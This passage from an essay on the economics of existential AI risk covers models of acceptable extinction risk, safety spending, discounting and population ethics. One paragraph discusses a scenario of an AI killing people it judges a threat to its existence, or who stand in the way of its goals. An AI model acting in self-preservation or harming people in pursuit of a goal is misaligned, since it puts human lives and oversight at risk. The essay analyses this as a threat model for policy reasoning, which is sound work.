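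Jones's second model supports a fairly strong case for waiting if safety research makes any progress. With γ = 2 and a one-time risk of 3 percent, which is below the 4.9 percent cutoff, adopting the AI now is better than never adopting it. But waiting a year is better still if research in that year lowers the risk by more than about 0.14 percentage points. People lose little by waiting a year because they keep growing richer in the meantime. Jones says that it may be best to wait until nobody can reduce the risk further, and that calculations like his apply only then.

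### One planner and one known risk

All of these models have a single decision-maker who weighs everyone's welfare, but nobody is in that position. Jones suggests in his slides that entrepreneurs may not be very risk-averse, and Growiec and Prettner make a similar point about the heads of AI labs. If a lab's leaders have log utility and the public has γ = 2, the leaders would accept a 33 percent risk in Jones's first model, while the public would accept 4 percent. Competition widens the gap because a racing lab doesn't take into account most of the danger it creates.

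The planner also knows the risk in advance. In the first model, a planner with log utility runs the AI for 40 years if the yearly extinction risk is 1 percent and not at all if it is 2 percent, and experts' estimates of the risk differ by much more than that. Suppose the two rates are equally likely. A planner who must decide without learning the true rate runs the AI for 7.5 years, accepts an 11 percent chance of extinction, and gains 0.6 percent in expected welfare. A planner who could learn the rate first would gain 5.9 percent on average, nearly ten times as much. Jones says the answer depends on parameters that nobody can measure precisely. His results are better evidence for the value of learning the risk than for any particular cutoff.

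Finally, the models treat extinction as the sum of individual deaths. A 10 percent chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of 10 percent of people, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and that accounting for this could lower the cutoffs. Growiec and Prettner cite an evolutionary argument that natural selection should make people more averse to risks that hit everyone together than to equal risks that hit people separately.

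A simpler reason to treat a 10 percent chance of extinction differently from the loss of a tenth of the population is that a population can recover from the loss but not from extinction. This reason doesn't depend on any special aversion to risk. If the population recovers steadily over 50 years and the effective discount rate is 2 percent, losing a tenth of it reduces total future welfare by about 3.7 percent, whereas a 10 percent chance of extinction reduces expected future welfare by the full 10 percent.

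## Can cost-benefit analysis handle a risk to everyone?

When a government considers building a crash barrier, its economists estimate how many deaths the barrier would prevent, multiply that number by the value of a statistical life, and compare the result with the cost. The models of growth and extinction were used to study how much danger to accept from AI. If companies are going to build AI anyway, a government still has to decide how much to spend on making it safer, and it can use the crash-barrier method to estimate that amount.

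### What the method recommends

Jones (2025) begins *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* with the value US agencies place on a statistical life, about 10 million dollars. At that value, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head (about 85,000 dollars). But the payment protects all of a person's remaining years, perhaps 40. Spread over 10 to 20 years, it comes to roughly 6 to 12 percent of income a year.

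That would be a fair price for removing the whole risk. Real spending would remove only part of it, so Jones derives a formula with three factors:

$$\frac{s}{1-s}=\eta\times\delta\times v$$

Here s is the share of income to spend on safety, and δ is the risk. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of a person's remaining life, v, is about 180 years of consumption. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, the formula gives 1.8 percent. Jones was guessing at both the effectiveness and the risk. In slides for a talk four months later, he made spending ten times as effective and the risk a tenth as large, and got 1.8 percent again.

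The full model has a one-time extinction risk of 1 percent that arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones reports that the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. If the initial risk is 0.5 percent instead, the figure falls to 8.3 percent.

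Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. The best budget averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs. This happens when the risk is so small, or spending so ineffective, that even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones said he couldn't give an exact figure but recommended spending at least 1 percent of US GDP, or more than 310 billion dollars a year.

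Jones supports these numbers with a comparison to Covid-19. The disease had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent, and Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP by cutting back on economic activity to avoid it. He acknowledges that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown 4 percent to be the right amount. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) points out another weakness in the comparison. People who stayed at home mainly protected themselves, whereas nobody can buy private protection against extinction.

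### A mismatch in the baseline

The 15.8 percent figure conflicts with others in the same March 2025 draft. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP each year for ten years would cost about 1.6 years' GDP, but Jones values removing all the avoidable risk at only 0.6 of a year's GDP. His formula understates the cost tenfold because the spending lasts ten years, while he measures the value of life in single years of consumption.

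A year's GDP is 85,000 dollars per person. Under the baseline assumptions, spending all of it would lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth 25,000 dollars per person at 10 million dollars a life. When the units match, the best baseline budget is therefore zero, and the 15.8 percent budget corresponds to a risk of 10 percent instead of 1 percent. The simulations use the same formula, so their average is also too high.

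The three-factor calculation holds up better. Its 1.8 percent becomes the share of one year's income to spend over the whole decade. That is 0.18 percent a year, which for the United States is still about 56 billion dollars annually.

### A case that leaves out future generations

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, avoid this problem by comparing total costs with total benefits. They consider a package of measures that would cost the US government less than $400 billion over a decade and would target nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They assume the package would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points.

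Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, so the package would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At 7 million dollars each, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth 1.27 trillion dollars. Discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years reduces this to 646 billion dollars, about 517 billion of which would go to Americans already alive. The package is therefore worth its cost even without counting the benefits to foreigners and future generations.

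Shulman and Thornley think the usual argument from future generations would justify too much sacrifice by people alive today. If it would be an overwhelming loss for future people never to exist, governments should impose extreme costs on the living for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject any government that tried. Under cost-benefit analysis, people would pay about what their own safety is worth to them. Shulman and Thornley expect this to reduce existential risk by almost as much as a policy based on the argument from future generations. Voters could still choose to pay for measures that mainly help the distant future, such as refuges where survivors could rebuild.

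The weak point is the estimate that the package would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a large set of worlds that fit the present evidence and judging that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. If the true figure were below 0.062 points, the package would fail their test. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the $400 billion, so the result does not support an enormous AI safety budget.

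### Is everyone's life worth the sum of single lives?

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from extra pay in dangerous jobs and from sales of products like smoke alarms and bicycle helmets, where the risks are often around 1 in 10,000. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a risk of that size can't pay $10 million to avoid certain death, so the amount they would pay per unit of risk must fall as the risk grows.

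Jones's earlier utility function shows how quickly simple multiplication becomes inaccurate as the risk grows. If γ = 2 and a year of life is worth six years of consumption, a person would permanently give up a share 6p/(1 + 6p) of their consumption to escape an immediate risk of death p. Multiplying the risk by the value of life gives 6p. At a risk of 1 percent, the two answers are close, at 5.7 and 6 percent. At 10 percent, they are 37.5 and 60 percent. At 20 percent, simple multiplication gives 120 percent, which is more than the person consumes.

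Extinction also differs in kind from the risks in the data. A driver who buys a safer car expects their children and country to carry on even if the driver dies. The price they pay therefore does not measure what they would pay to protect their children and country as well.

Jones again values extinction as the sum of individual deaths. Chevalier tests this assumption against what governments spend on asteroid defence. She puts the yearly chance that an asteroid devastates the United States at 2.4 in a million, and guesses that a decade of NASA work costing about 3 billion dollars has halved it. Over ten years this saves an expected 4,000 or so American lives at roughly 0.75 million dollars each, about a tenth of the 7.5 million dollars at which Jones values a life ten years from now.

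About two fifths of the danger in this estimate comes from asteroids that could destroy only a city, which makes the implied value of life too low. Excluding them raises it to about 1.2 million dollars, still far below 7.5 million. But low spending doesn't prove that people place a low value on survival. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, only 9 percent of Americans thought NASA should stay out of asteroid defence. She suggests that voters may struggle to judge spending on very unlikely events, and that countries rely on each other to pay for asteroid defence. Most countries spend almost nothing on it. Her evidence is more useful for predicting how much governments will spend on AI safety than for working out how much they should spend.

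### What would the money buy?

Nobody has measured how effectively spending reduces the risk, which matters as much to the analysis as the value placed on life. In Jones's baseline, spending a year of US GDP, about 31 trillion dollars, lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect 0.4 trillion dollars to lower it by 0.1 points, about 30 times as much per dollar. This gap explains why their package passes a cost-benefit test and Jones's corrected baseline fails one.

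The case for safety spending also depends on how quickly its returns diminish. In Jones's formula, the first dollar is only about 40 percent more productive than the average dollar would be if a full year's GDP were spent. But a few cheap precautions might provide much of the benefit, with more expensive ones adding little. Spending a few billion dollars could then be an excellent investment even if spending several trillion were a waste.

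What counts as safety spending is also unclear. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, slides for a 2025 conference, Lashkari observes that most proposals for reducing catastrophic AI risk would also affect how fast AI develops. Their main cost might be lost growth, which safety budgets don't include.

Joshua Gans (not the Gan who built the three-lab model) takes this further in a reply to Jones. He argues that the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its progress dramatically, and that people won't do this because AI is too valuable. He then uses that value to question the risk itself. In the scenario he considers, an AI kills people because it thinks they threaten its existence. Gans argues that people have no reason to threaten something so valuable, so the AI has no reason to kill them unless it stops being economically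 valuable.

This reply covers only one motive. An AI could also kill people because they were in the way of some other goal, or as a side effect of pursuing it. The value of AI in general doesn't protect any particular system, since companies retire old models when better ones arrive. Gans himself thinks people should pay more attention to malicious humans with powerful AI, a danger his argument doesn't address. His point about cost is stronger. If slowing down is the only thing that works, extra money for safety research won't help much.

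### Several catastrophes at once

Governments usually assess projects one at a time, which works for small projects. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that this approach can fail when the projects are large enough to change how rich a society is.

In one of their examples, two catastrophes will each halve future consumption unless someone prevents them. Preventing either one costs 35 percent of consumption, both now and later. Utility is −1/c, which corresponds to γ = 2, and there is no discounting:

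| | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

While a society faces both catastrophes, preventing either is worth 40 percent of consumption, so each project passes a cost-benefit test. But once the society has prevented one, its future is richer, and losing half of it would do less harm. Preventing the other is then worth only 33 percent, which is less than it costs, so the best choice is to prevent only one.

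Dealing with the worst catastrophe first doesn't always work either. Martin and Pindyck give an example with three catastrophes in which preventing the first offers by far the largest benefit for its cost, yet the best policy is to prevent only the other two.

These examples involve lost consumption, but extinction risks can interact in the opposite way. Suppose humanity faces two independent risks of extinction, each 50 percent, so its chance of survival is 25 percent. Removing one risk adds 25 percentage points, and removing both adds 75. If removing each risk costs the equivalent of 30 points of survival, a government that assesses the two projects separately will reject both, even though together they would add 75 points for the equivalent of 60. AI safety is therefore worth more to a society that also has pandemics and nuclear weapons under control.

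This matters a great deal for budgets of 10 or 20 percent of US GDP, but not much for Shulman and Thornley's package, which would cost about 0.13 percent a year.

### When expected losses have no limit

All these calculations start from known probabilities. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) shows that when people have to learn the probabilities from limited experience, the expected loss can become infinite. This result is known as the dismal theorem.

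Let C be future consumption, with today's set to 1, and let Y be the logarithm of C, so that Y measures growth. An extra unit of consumption in the future is worth C^(−γ), which equals e^(−γY). The amount that people would give up today for one certain extra unit in the future is then

$$E[M]=e^{-\rho}\,E\left[e^{-\gamma Y}\right]$$

Suppose Y follows a bell curve with mean μ and a known standard deviation s. The formula becomes

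$$E[M]=e^{-\rho-\gamma\mu+\gamma^2s^2/2}$$

This is always finite, but it rises fast with s. If γ is 2, uncertainty multiplies the answer by 7.4 when s is 1, about 3,000 when s is 2, and 66 million when s is 3.

In practice, people have to estimate s from n observations and allow for the possibility that it is much larger than their estimate. In Weitzman's model, the weight they put on very large values of s is roughly proportional to s^(−(n+k)), where k reflects what they believed beforehand. If n + k is 10, doubling s from 2 to 4 cuts its weight about a thousandfold but multiplies the effect of uncertainty by 26 billion. As s grows, the effect increases faster than the weight falls, so the average effect over all possible values of s is infinite.

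Averaging over s turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution, whose fat tails mean that outcomes become rarer only slowly as they get more extreme. Under a bell curve, the chance of a result at least ten standard deviations below the mean is about 1 in 10²³. Under a Student-t distribution with ten degrees of freedom, the chance of a result at least ten scale units below the mean is about 1 in 1.3 million. More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount makes it thin enough to avoid the theorem's conclusion. Taken literally, the theorem means there is no limit to what people should give up today for a small, guaranteed increase in future consumption.

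Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepts that Weitzman makes an important point about choosing probability distributions, but argues that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objects first to the utility function, in which zero consumption is infinitely bad. A society with such preferences would pay 10 trillion dollars to deflect an asteroid even if the odds of it hitting were 1 in 10^1,000,000.

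Fat tails alone don't produce the result. In Nordhaus's simplified version, the probability density of consumption c near zero is proportional to c^k, and expected utility is finite as long as γ is less than k + 2. If γ is 2.5 and k is 1.5, the expected loss is finite, but if γ is 3.5 and k is 1, it is infinite. A firm upper limit on the unknown quantity also removes the problem. For climate change, Nordhaus proposes a limit of about 12°C of warming for each doubling of carbon dioxide, based on ice cores, but there is no comparable record for AI.

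He also looks at economic disasters in 188 countries since 1950 and finds that their distribution doesn't have a fat enough tail for the theorem to apply. This is weak evidence about the risk of extinction, because if humanity had gone extinct, no one would be left to collect the data.

His objection that Weitzman's theorem contains no policy matters more for decisions, because a government can't work out what to do from an infinite expected loss alone. If nobody can deflect the largest asteroids, their danger is no reason to spend more on deflection. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) replied that his formal model was somewhat arbitrary, but that others would have roughly similar implications.

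Both economists accept the same solution, which is to put a finite value on the worst outcome. In Jones's utility function with γ = 2, a year of life is worth nothing once consumption falls to a seventh of today's level, and below that it is worse than death. The dismal theorem depends on what happens as consumption nears zero, where starvation becomes infinitely worse than death. If death is the worst that can happen, the loss is finite. Weitzman proposes a limit based on something like the value of a statistical life, but for civilisation as a whole, and expects it to be very large. His solution therefore depends on the value of everyone's life at once, a number that Chevalier and Lashkari question.

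### When nobody knows the odds

Estimates of extinction risk from AI can differ a hundredfold. The Australian Treasury lecture argues that giving up cost-benefit analysis under such Knightian uncertainty would leave no disciplined way to think about the size of the loss. One way to keep using it is to calculate how much good a programme would have to do to be worth its cost.

With Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, the lives of all 330 million Americans ten years from now are worth about 1,170 trillion dollars today, so each percentage point of extinction risk is worth 11.7 trillion. The table shows what share of the risk a programme would have to remove. The larger programme costs 1 percent of US GDP for ten years:

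| Risk of extinction | 10 billion dollars | 3.1 trillion dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | More than all of it |
| 1% | 0.09% | 26% |
| 10% | 0.009% | 2.6% |

People whose estimates of the risk differ a hundredfold can all support the smaller programme, as long as they think it would remove at least 1 percent of the danger. They can't all support the larger one, because someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent should reject it even if it worked perfectly.

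Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, accuses longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, of "Pascalian fanaticism", in which tiny probabilities of vast outcomes dominate every decision. He illustrates this with a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. A mugger with no weapon asks for a wallet containing 10 dollars and promises to bring back a million. Someone who maximises expected money should hand it over if they think the chance that the mugger keeps his word is above 1 in 100,000. If they think the chance is lower, the mugger can still persuade them by promising a large enough sum.

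The charge of fanaticism doesn't fit a 1 percent risk to people who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley estimate that the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in a nuclear war, engineered pandemic or AI disaster over the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. People don't consider it fanatical to wear a seat belt against that smaller risk. The charge has more force when someone multiplies a very small change in risk by trillions of possible future people.

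Naudé mentions two remedies, putting a limit on utility or ignoring very small probabilities. With a limit, further losses hardly count beyond some point. Ignoring small probabilities is dangerous when there are many such risks. If a regulator ignored every risk below 1 in 10,000, it could approve 500 AI projects that each had a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing extinction, and the combined risk would be about 2.5 percent.

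Lashkari suggests a decision rule called max-min, which doesn't need a single probability, for people who dislike unknown odds. They consider every probability they find plausible, work out the worst expected result for each policy, and choose the policy whose worst result is best. Suppose the 3.1-trillion-dollar programme would remove a tenth of the risk, which lies somewhere between 0.1 and 10 percent. The worst case is a 10 percent risk, where the programme is worth 11.7 trillion dollars, so the government should fund it. But if the programme might also be useless, the worst case is a 10 percent risk and 3.1 trillion dollars wasted, so the government should do nothing. The recommendation therefore depends on whether the government also doubts that the spending would work.

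Another rule, minimax regret, is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the shortfall from what would have been best in hindsight. A government that funds the programme could waste at most 3.1 trillion dollars. One that refuses could miss a net gain of 8.6 trillion, so the rule favours funding even though the programme might be useless. This result depends on the highest risk that anyone takes seriously, which here is 10 percent. If it were below about 5 percent, funding would carry the larger possible regret.

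## Does discounting make extinction count for too little?

Shulman and Thornley's package of safety measures passed a cost-benefit test over a ten-year horizon, even though they discounted the lives it would save at 7 percent a year. Over a century, the same rate would reduce the weight given to a life to about a thousandth of its present level, and a government that used it for every decision would have little reason to care whether anyone was alive in 2126. Whether the rate makes sense depends on what it is supposed to measure.

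### What goes into a discount rate

Economists usually build the discount rate for consumption from the Ramsey rule:

$$r=\rho+\gamma g$$

The name comes from Frank Ramsey, whose 1928 paper on saving supplied the idea, though not this formula. Pure time preference, ρ, is the rate at which we discount future welfare just because it comes later. The other term, γg, accounts for people getting richer. If consumption grows at a rate g, the welfare from one more dollar falls by about γg a year. With ρ at 1 percent, γ at 2 and growth at 2 percent, r is 5 percent, so 100 dollars a century from now is worth less than one dollar today. If people a century from now were no richer than today, the same 100 dollars would be worth 37 dollars today.

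A third reason to discount is that nobody may be there to benefit. The UK government gives this reason its own term in its discount rate formula. Oxera's *A formula for success* (2020) gives the formula as r = δ + L + μg, where δ is impatience, L allows for events that would wipe out a project's returns, and μg is the growth term. The Treasury sets these at 0.5, 1 and 2 percent, for a discount rate of 3.5 percent.

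Small differences in the rate become enormous over long periods:

| Yearly rate | Weight of welfare a century away | Lives in 500 years that count as much as one life today |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 1.6 |
| 1% | 37% | 145 |
| 5% | 0.8% | 39 billion |

In the Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh pointed out that at a 5 percent discount rate, Christopher Columbus would count for more than all 8 billion people alive today. He thought rates of 3 to 5 percent made sense for comparing streams of income but were poorly suited to valuing the survival of future generations.

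### Stern and Nordhaus

The best-known argument over these numbers concerned climate change. Nicholas Stern, who led a review of the subject for the British government in 2006, saw no ethical reason to give people less weight because they are born later. He set ρ at 0.1 percent a year, only to allow for the chance that humanity won't exist. That rate implies a nearly 10 percent chance of extinction per century. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 for the coming century, which Leigh cites, would raise the rate to 0.18 percent.

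Stern's discount rate for consumption was 1.4 percent, with γ at 1 and growth of 1.3 percent. William Nordhaus preferred a ρ of 1.5 percent and a γ of 2, which gave a rate of about 5.5 percent, close to the return he saw on investment. Climate damage of $100 a century from now is worth $25 today at Stern's rate and about 50 cents at Nordhaus's. Stern therefore wanted strong action immediately, while Nordhaus wanted mild controls that tightened over decades.

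Nordhaus had a good reason for looking at markets, because if ordinary investments earn 5.5 percent, a climate project that earns 1.4 percent leaves future people poorer than they could have been. He also imagined a climate problem costing 0.1 percent of consumption every year, starting in about two centuries and lasting forever. On Stern's assumptions, people today should give up 56 percent of a year's consumption to prevent it. With ρ at 1.5 percent and the other assumptions unchanged, the figure falls to about 0.3 percent.

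The market evidence is less clear than this suggests. Returns on shares include compensation for risk, and people who aren't born yet don't trade. Individuals also discount the future far more steeply than macroeconomic models assume. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites an average rate of about 33 percent a year from experiments with adults, against about 5 percent in the models. Nobody proposes using 33 percent for climate policy, so even people who base discount rates on observed behaviour have to choose which behaviour to use.

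Extinction also removes Nordhaus's alternative, which is to leave descendants a hotter planet but more capital, so that they may be better off on balance. If humanity goes extinct, no one will be left to use the capital. A society can still invest first and buy safety later if the danger is distant, but this makes much less sense for a risk that might arrive within ten years.

Stern's objection to pure time preference also influenced UK government guidance, which records his review's conclusion that it is indefensible when a policy makes large, practically irreversible transfers of wealth from the future to the present. Dropping it lowers the discount rate from 3.5 percent to 3 percent. Most of what remains is the growth term, which has no obvious place in a calculation about lives.

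### Lost income and lost lives

*Comparing Time Present with Time Future*, an article on Stern's discounting, links the growth term in the discount rate to the likelihood that consumption per person will rise. Higher consumption is a reason to worry less about taking a dollar from someone richer, but not about their death, because someone who dies loses the whole value of being alive, which rises with income.

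If consumption grows 2 percent a year, people a century from now will consume about seven times as much as people today. In Jones's utility function with γ at 2, one more dollar is then worth a fiftieth as much to them as to people now, but a year of their lives is worth 14 percent more.

An analyst who measures everything in dollars can get the same answer, but only by raising the value of life as people get richer. In this example, the dollar value of a year of life rises about sixtyfold in a century, which slightly more than offsets the growth term. The common mistake is to discount at the full rate while keeping the value of life at today's $10 million. Shulman and Thornley do this, but over only ten years, and their argument for spending is more cautious as a result.

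Stern and Nordhaus disagree much less without the growth term. A year of life a century away keeps 90 percent of its weight at Stern's ρ and 23 percent at Nordhaus's. These weights differ by a factor of about four, while the weights they give to money a century away differ by a factor of about fifty.

### When nobody knows the right rate

Weitzman showed in 1998 that uncertainty about the discount rate is a reason to use a lower rate for the distant future. Suppose the right rate is either 1 or 5 percent, with equal odds. A payment of 100 dollars in 200 years is worth 13.50 dollars today at 1 percent and almost nothing at 5 percent, so on average it is worth about 6.80 dollars. A constant rate of 1.35 percent gives the same value, while the average rate of 3 percent gives only about 25 cents. The equivalent constant rate is 2.8 percent over ten years and 1.7 percent over a century, and it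 keeps falling towards 1 percent because the high-rate case soon contributes almost nothing to the average.

The British government adopted a schedule of this kind. In 2002 the consultancy Oxera proposed one in *Social time preference rate for use in long term discounting*, using data on past movements in interest rates. The rate is 3.5 percent for the first 30 years, 3 percent up to year 75 and 2.5 percent up to year 125, eventually falling to 1 percent. The effect within a century is modest, since 100 pounds due in 100 years is worth about 5 pounds today under the schedule and 3 pounds at a constant 3.5 percent.

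Uncertainty about interest rates is mostly uncertainty about money, so the schedule doesn't apply directly to lives. But the same averaging can be applied to moral uncertainty about ρ. If someone thinks Stern's 0.1 percent and Nordhaus's 1.5 percent are equally likely to be right and averages the two valuations, 94 percent of the value they assign to an endless future comes from the valuation at Stern's rate. This assumes that moral views can reasonably be averaged like forecasts, which many philosophers dispute.

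### When policy changes the rate

Stern could treat the chance of extinction as fixed because climate policy, as he modelled it, hardly affected that chance. AI safety policy is meant to change the chance of extinction, so an analyst who leaves that chance inside a fixed discount rate will get the wrong answer.

In the earlier example, a permanent extinction hazard of 1 percent a year raised the total discount rate from 2 to 3 percent and cut the value of the future from 50 units to 33. A programme that removed the hazard would restore the value to 50. But an analyst who kept using 3 percent would value the future at 33 units with or without the programme and conclude that preventing extinction was worth nothing.

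Growiec and Prettner describe a related problem that remains even when the analyst calculates correctly. In their model, a selfish person faces a yearly chance m of dying individually and a yearly chance M of dying with everyone else, and discounts by roughly the sum of the two. A family of constant size that cares equally about its descendants discounts only by M, because having children can make up for individual deaths but not for extinction. They conclude that people who become aware of a greater risk of extinction grow more impatient and have less incentive to prevent it.

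This holds for some kinds of prevention and fails for others. With ρ at 1 percent, the future is worth 1/(0.01 + M). These are the gains from three ways of reducing the hazard:

| | Hazard of 0.1% a year | Hazard of 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the hazard by 0.1 points | 9.1 | 0.28 |
| Halve the hazard | 4.3 | 11.9 |
| Remove the hazard | 9.1 | 83 |

The paradox appears only in the first row. A small fixed cut in risk is worth little to a society that expects to die soon anyway, but a measure that removes a given share of the danger is worth more when the danger is greater. Safety research on a single dominant threat probably belongs in the second or third row. The paradox is also weaker if the danger is temporary, because anyone who survives the next decade or two can then expect a long future.

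### Jones's surprising result

One might expect anyone who cares more about the future to accept less risk of extinction. Jones finds that this is true if AI only makes people richer, and that the opposite is true if it also makes them live longer. In his second model, the effective discount rate is ρ − b + m, where b is the birth rate and m is mortality. Births lower it because a growing population gives later years more weight. These are the highest acceptable risks for an AI that delivers infinite consumption:

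| Curvature | ρ − b = 1%, mortality unchanged | ρ − b = 1%, mortality halved | ρ − b = −0.45%, mortality unchanged | ρ − b = −0.45%, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 93% | 95% | 91% | 99% |
| γ = 2 | 7.1% | 30% | 3.1% | 91% |
| γ = 3 | 2.6% | 27% | 0.9% | 91% |

Without health gains, the acceptable risk falls as the effective discount rate r falls, which follows from the earlier calculations for γ = 2. A future at the ceiling of utility is worth 7/r, and ordinary growth falls short of that by 1/(r + 0.02), which is the gain from AI. At an r of 0.55 percent, the future is worth 1,273 and the gain is 39, so the acceptable risk is 3.1 percent. At 0.1 percent, the future is worth 7,000 and the gain is 48, so the acceptable risk is 0.7 percent. As r approaches zero, the value of the future grows without limit while the gain never exceeds 50, so the acceptable risk falls to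 zero.

Halving mortality lowers r by 0.5 percentage points. In the case with less discounting, r falls from 0.55 to 0.05 percent, and the value of the future rises from 1,273 to 14,000. Ordinary growth without the AI is worth only 1,234, so the planner would accept any extinction risk below 91 percent.

Nearly all of that jump comes from population. Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so when fewer people die, the population grows half a percentage point faster forever. If the birth rate is 1 percent, more than half of the value in the 91 percent case comes after the year 3400, when the population would be over a thousand times today's.

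Jones anticipates this objection and answers it with a world in which the same number of people are born each year and welfare is not discounted. Doubling their lifespans then justifies an extinction risk of up to 50 percent, because the planner counts the same number of people, each living twice as long. In the revised model that Houlden describes, if individuals discount their own later years at 1 percent but society doesn't discount later generations, a 100-year life expectancy is worth 50 years and a 200-year one is worth 67. The acceptable risk is then 25 percent, the same as the cutoff in Jones's slides.

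The 90 percent figure therefore results from assuming endless population growth. Tolerance for risk stays high without that assumption, but only if the population is still allowed to double. If births fell enough to keep the population constant, a planner who simply added up welfare year by year would see no gain from longer lives, and with low discounting the acceptable risk would return to nearly zero.

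The forum post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* puts population growth directly into the formula and finds that the acceptable risk rises linearly with it. If AI raised population growth from 1 to 2 percent, the highest acceptable risk would be 52 percent. To make the planner more cautious, the post then uses the logarithm of population, which lowers that limit to 36 percent. This second figure isn't reliable, because the post sets today's population to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, the same value given to extinction.

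Ord, in *Robust Longterm Comparisons*, gives a simpler way to see when discounting matters. If a technology permanently multiplies everyone's welfare by k and humanity survives its arrival with probability s, the gamble is worth taking when

$$s>\frac{1}{k}$$

Discounting scales the gain and the loss equally, so it cancels out. The size of the future population also cancels out if the technology doesn't change that size. Jones's 50 percent case has k = 2. Infinite consumption is different because its advantage over ordinary growth is temporary.

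The discount rate does matter a great deal when the choice is about delay. Ord notes that people worried about AI mostly want to develop it more slowly, rather than never. Suppose a technology would double welfare forever but carries a 10 percent risk of extinction if developed today. At a discount rate of 2 percent, waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than 0.8 percentage points. At 0.1 percent, the reduction only has to exceed 0.04 points.

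### People who would never exist

Choosing a discount rate doesn't settle whether people who would never be born count at all. Leigh sets out two answers from the philosopher Derek Parfit. On the total view, an outcome's value depends on the total wellbeing in it, so extinction destroys the value of every worthwhile life that would have followed. On a strict person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. Extinction is then terrible for the people it kills, but their unborn descendants lose nothing because they never exist.

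If people alive today have 40 years left on average, extinction would take about 320 billion years of life from them. If humanity would otherwise have lasted another million years at its present size, the undiscounted loss on the total view, which includes future people, is 25,000 times as large.

Each view has uncomfortable implications. The total view can favour a vast population with lives barely worth living over a smaller, happy one. Shulman and Thornley object that it can require extreme sacrifices from the present generation. Its case for preventing extinction also depends on the future being good on balance. Leigh cites an argument that the suffering of wild animals may already outweigh the wellbeing on Earth, in which case human survival might matter partly because people could one day reduce that suffering. On a strict person-affecting view, there is nothing wrong with extinction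 if everyone alive freely decides to have no children. This view is also hard to apply to long-term policy, because a large change in policy affects who meets whom and therefore who is born, so the people who inherit a ruined planet can't say that they would have been better off under a different policy.

Discounting sometimes serves as a rough stand-in for the person-affecting view, on which unborn people don't count. If the population is constant and everyone now alive has 40 years left, they account for 4 percent of the future's discounted value at a discount rate of 0.1 percent a year, 33 percent at 1 percent and 86 percent at 5 percent. But a high rate also reduces the weight of the later years of people already alive, while giving nearly full weight to a child born next year. Someone who holds the person-affecting view should leave unborn people out and discount living people's future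 years at whatever rate seems right.

Bostrom's calculations in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* showed that a person-affecting view does not always favour caution about AI. In that model, a higher discount rate delays the best launch date if AI only lengthens life. If AI also makes life much better, a higher discount rate can bring that date forward, because people want the better life sooner.

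### A risk in the next decade or two

Many of the people building advanced AI expect the greatest danger to come soon, and over short periods discounting can't remove much. Suppose everyone alive today has 40 years left and extinction comes in ten years, so each person loses 30 years. The table gives the loss in discounted years of life per person alive today, and the last column assumes that humanity would otherwise have continued indefinitely at its present size:

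| Pure time preference | Loss to people alive today | Loss including later generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | No limit |
| 0.1% | 29 | 990 |
| 1% | 23 | 90 |
| 2% | 18 | 41 |
| 5% | 9 | 12 |

Raising the discount rate from 0.1 to 2 percent cuts the loss that includes later generations by a factor of 24, but it cuts the present generation's loss by little more than a third. If extinction comes in twenty years instead, the loss to people alive today is still 55 percent of its undiscounted value at a rate of 2 percent. At 5 percent, it is less than a third of that value in either case, but 5 percent is a rate for income, and most of it is usually the growth term, which doesn't apply to lives.

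If a year of life is worth 250,000 dollars, removing a 1 percent risk of extinction ten years from now would be worth about 73,000 dollars to each American at an annual discount rate of 0.1 percent, 46,000 at 2 percent and 24,000 at 5 percent. These figures are conservative, because what people pay for safety already reflects any discounting of their own later years. Jones's spending model discounts only for the years before the danger arrives, at 1 percent a year, which reduces the value of preventing a catastrophe a decade away by less than 10 percent.

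Raising the discount rate from 0.1 to 5 percent therefore changes the answer about threefold, while estimates of the risk itself can differ a hundredfold. A government that refuses to spend anything on a danger this close must think the risk is tiny or that the money wouldn't reduce it.

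## Does economic growth raise or lower the danger over time?

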